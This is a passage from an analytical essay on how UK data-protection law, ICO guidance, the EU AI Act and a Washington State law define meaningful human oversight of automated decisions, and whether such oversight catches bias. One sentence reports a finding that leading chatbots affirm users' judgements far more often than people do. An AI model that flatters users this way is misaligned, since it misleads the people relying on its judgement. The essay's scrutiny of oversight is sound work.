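The phrase "in the taking of the decision" matters for human-on-the-loop arrangements. A supervisor who watches a bank's stream of applications but never opens a particular one has taken no part in that decision, so the natural reading is that the safeguards apply. The same Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. For those services, a supervisor who could have stepped in would apparently be enough.

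Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards no longer apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if the AI strongly influenced the outcome. An applicant refused by software can demand human intervention under Article 22C, but an applicant refused by a case reviewer who spent 12 minutes with the file and the same score cannot. This is reasonable if the reviewer is good at catching errors, but it also gives organisations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO, the data-protection regulator, found that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement.

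The draft guidance in the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) tells organisations to ask whether the system makes a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant and whether it is solely automated. They should consider the three questions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point. Suppose software ranks 1,000 job applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50 CVs. The recruiter is closely involved in choosing among those 50, but the ranking alone decided the outcome for the other 950.

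The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator's consultation on the draft ran until 29 May, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

For recruitment, the regulator also expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. These are a supervisor's tasks, and they come closer to checking for bias against groups than anything in Articles 22A to 22D. But a small employer will often have too few cases in a month to compare groups reliably.

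### The EU AI Act and a law from Washington State

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software and credit scoring but not AI for detecting financial fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate to the circumstances, the overseers must be able to:

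- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation could assign case reviewers, who would use the power to disregard an output, or supervisors, who would use the power to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance, a stricter rule normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

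Sterz and colleagues find their first three conditions in these articles but little about intentions. They think the mention of automation bias seems out of place, because it singles out one psychological problem when there are many others, such as exhaustion. The Act also requires only awareness of automation bias, but in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who knew that a model discriminated relied on it as much as on the fair one. The Act does not mention selective adherence, which is a more direct threat to equal treatment.

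Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, find only five mentions of fairness in the Act's 144 pages and no definition in the binding part. They argue that oversight must nevertheless address discrimination, because freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right. They also criticise the Act for omitting rules on oversight by the organisation as a whole and on how long oversight should last.

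None of these duties binds employers or lenders until the postponed deadline of 2 December 2027. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained how to comply or who the person in the loop should be.

A 2020 Washington State law on the use of facial recognition by state and local agencies defines "meaningful human review" as review or oversight by trained people who have the authority to alter the decision (cited in Ben Green, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2022). The definition does not specify whether they must act before the decision takes effect.

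| Rule | In the loop or on the loop? | Must anyone show that the overseer caught bias? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In the loop, unless an exception applies | No |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Either, but decisions without a person in the loop need safeguards | No, though the regulator expects recruiters to review bias monthly |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Either | No |
| Washington State's facial recognition law | Either, on the wording of the definition | No |

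### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them, and as a result the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. An agency can point to the human check instead of fixing the software, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the person who signed off on the decision.

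The DWP's advances model fits part of this description. The department cited the employee's decision as a safeguard and kept the model running despite the disparities it had found. Yet staff also reduced the disparity for older people, so the safeguard had some effect. It is impossible to know whether the DWP would have withdrawn the model if it had no reviewers to cite, and the claim about legitimacy depends on questions like that.

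Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

A large organisation can gather such evidence. Suppose a lender wants to test whether its reviewers correct wrongful refusals equally often for two groups, and to be able to detect a difference between correction rates of 65 and 55 per cent. By Singh and colleagues' formula, it needs about 745 planted files, half from each group. Twenty reviewers could each get through their 37 or so in less than a day, although the lender should spread the files over several weeks to keep them inconspicuous. A firm with one reviewer would need most of a month of her time, and would have to run a much longer test to pass off that many invented files as ordinary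 work.

Defenders of oversight give reasons that don't depend on catching bias. Corrêa and colleagues concede that overseers may rely too much on the AI, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. But they also value oversight because a person can be held accountable for a decision, which software can't, and can show empathy. In their example, a teacher learns that a struggling pupil is caring for siblings and extends the deadlines instead of assuming the pupil is lazy. Human review also gives people someone to argue with, which is the purpose of the British rights to make representations and contest a decision.

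The argument from accountability is weaker if the accountable person had no power over the fault, as Sterz and colleagues' own account of responsibility implies. A reviewer's empathy can also be uneven. She may more readily accept an excuse from someone whose life resembles hers, which would widen the gap between groups.

The argument that human review lets people contest decisions holds up best against Green's evidence. A refused applicant can benefit from explaining a career gap to someone who can reverse the refusal, even if that person would never notice that the software penalises women. This is a good reason to keep human review, but not to accept it as a safeguard against group bias. Sterz and colleagues regard the evidence on oversight as mixed and want clearer conditions before anyone dismisses it.

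Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that research and the AI Act focus too much on one person and one machine. On her relational view, the quality of oversight depends on reviewers' dealings with colleagues, developers and the people whose cases they decide. For example, a loan officer learns what is unusual partly by asking colleagues, but may not ask if a score looks authoritative. Reviewers can also help developers correct the data and monitor the model, but only if the two groups work together.

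Banks supports the point about colleagues partly with a finding that leading chatbots affirm users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people do. That finding may not apply to a risk score, which isn't adjusted to please its user. The Colorado trial is more relevant, because larger teams improved more on some measures of fairness. But colleagues can also reinforce a prejudice, as the reported presumption of guilt among the Dutch investigators suggests.

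### The duty to inquire

English public law may already require something close to the first half of Green's proposal, because a public authority must take reasonable steps to get the information it needs for a decision. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with comprehensive schools instead. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. Lord Diplock found that the education secretary had not established whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

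Huq argues that when AI materially influences an official's decision, those steps should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the applicant's circumstances. The more the authority relies on the system, the more it should find out. This argument could be used against an authority that gave officials unexplained risk scores, as the Dutch tax authority did, and never checked how often the scores were wrong.

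However, the courts mostly let the authority choose its inquiries, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought them sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks it is, because heavy reliance on a system makes information about its reliability central to a rational decision. Craig's doubt seems justified in practice, since a claimant who knows almost nothing about a system will struggle to show which missing information was central.

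In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, that South Wales Police had breached its duty under the Equality Act by using live facial recognition without ever trying to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. Officers checked each match before acting on it, but the court held that this was not enough, partly because people make mistakes too. The duty binds public bodies such as the DWP, but private banks and employers that screen applicants have no equivalent duty.
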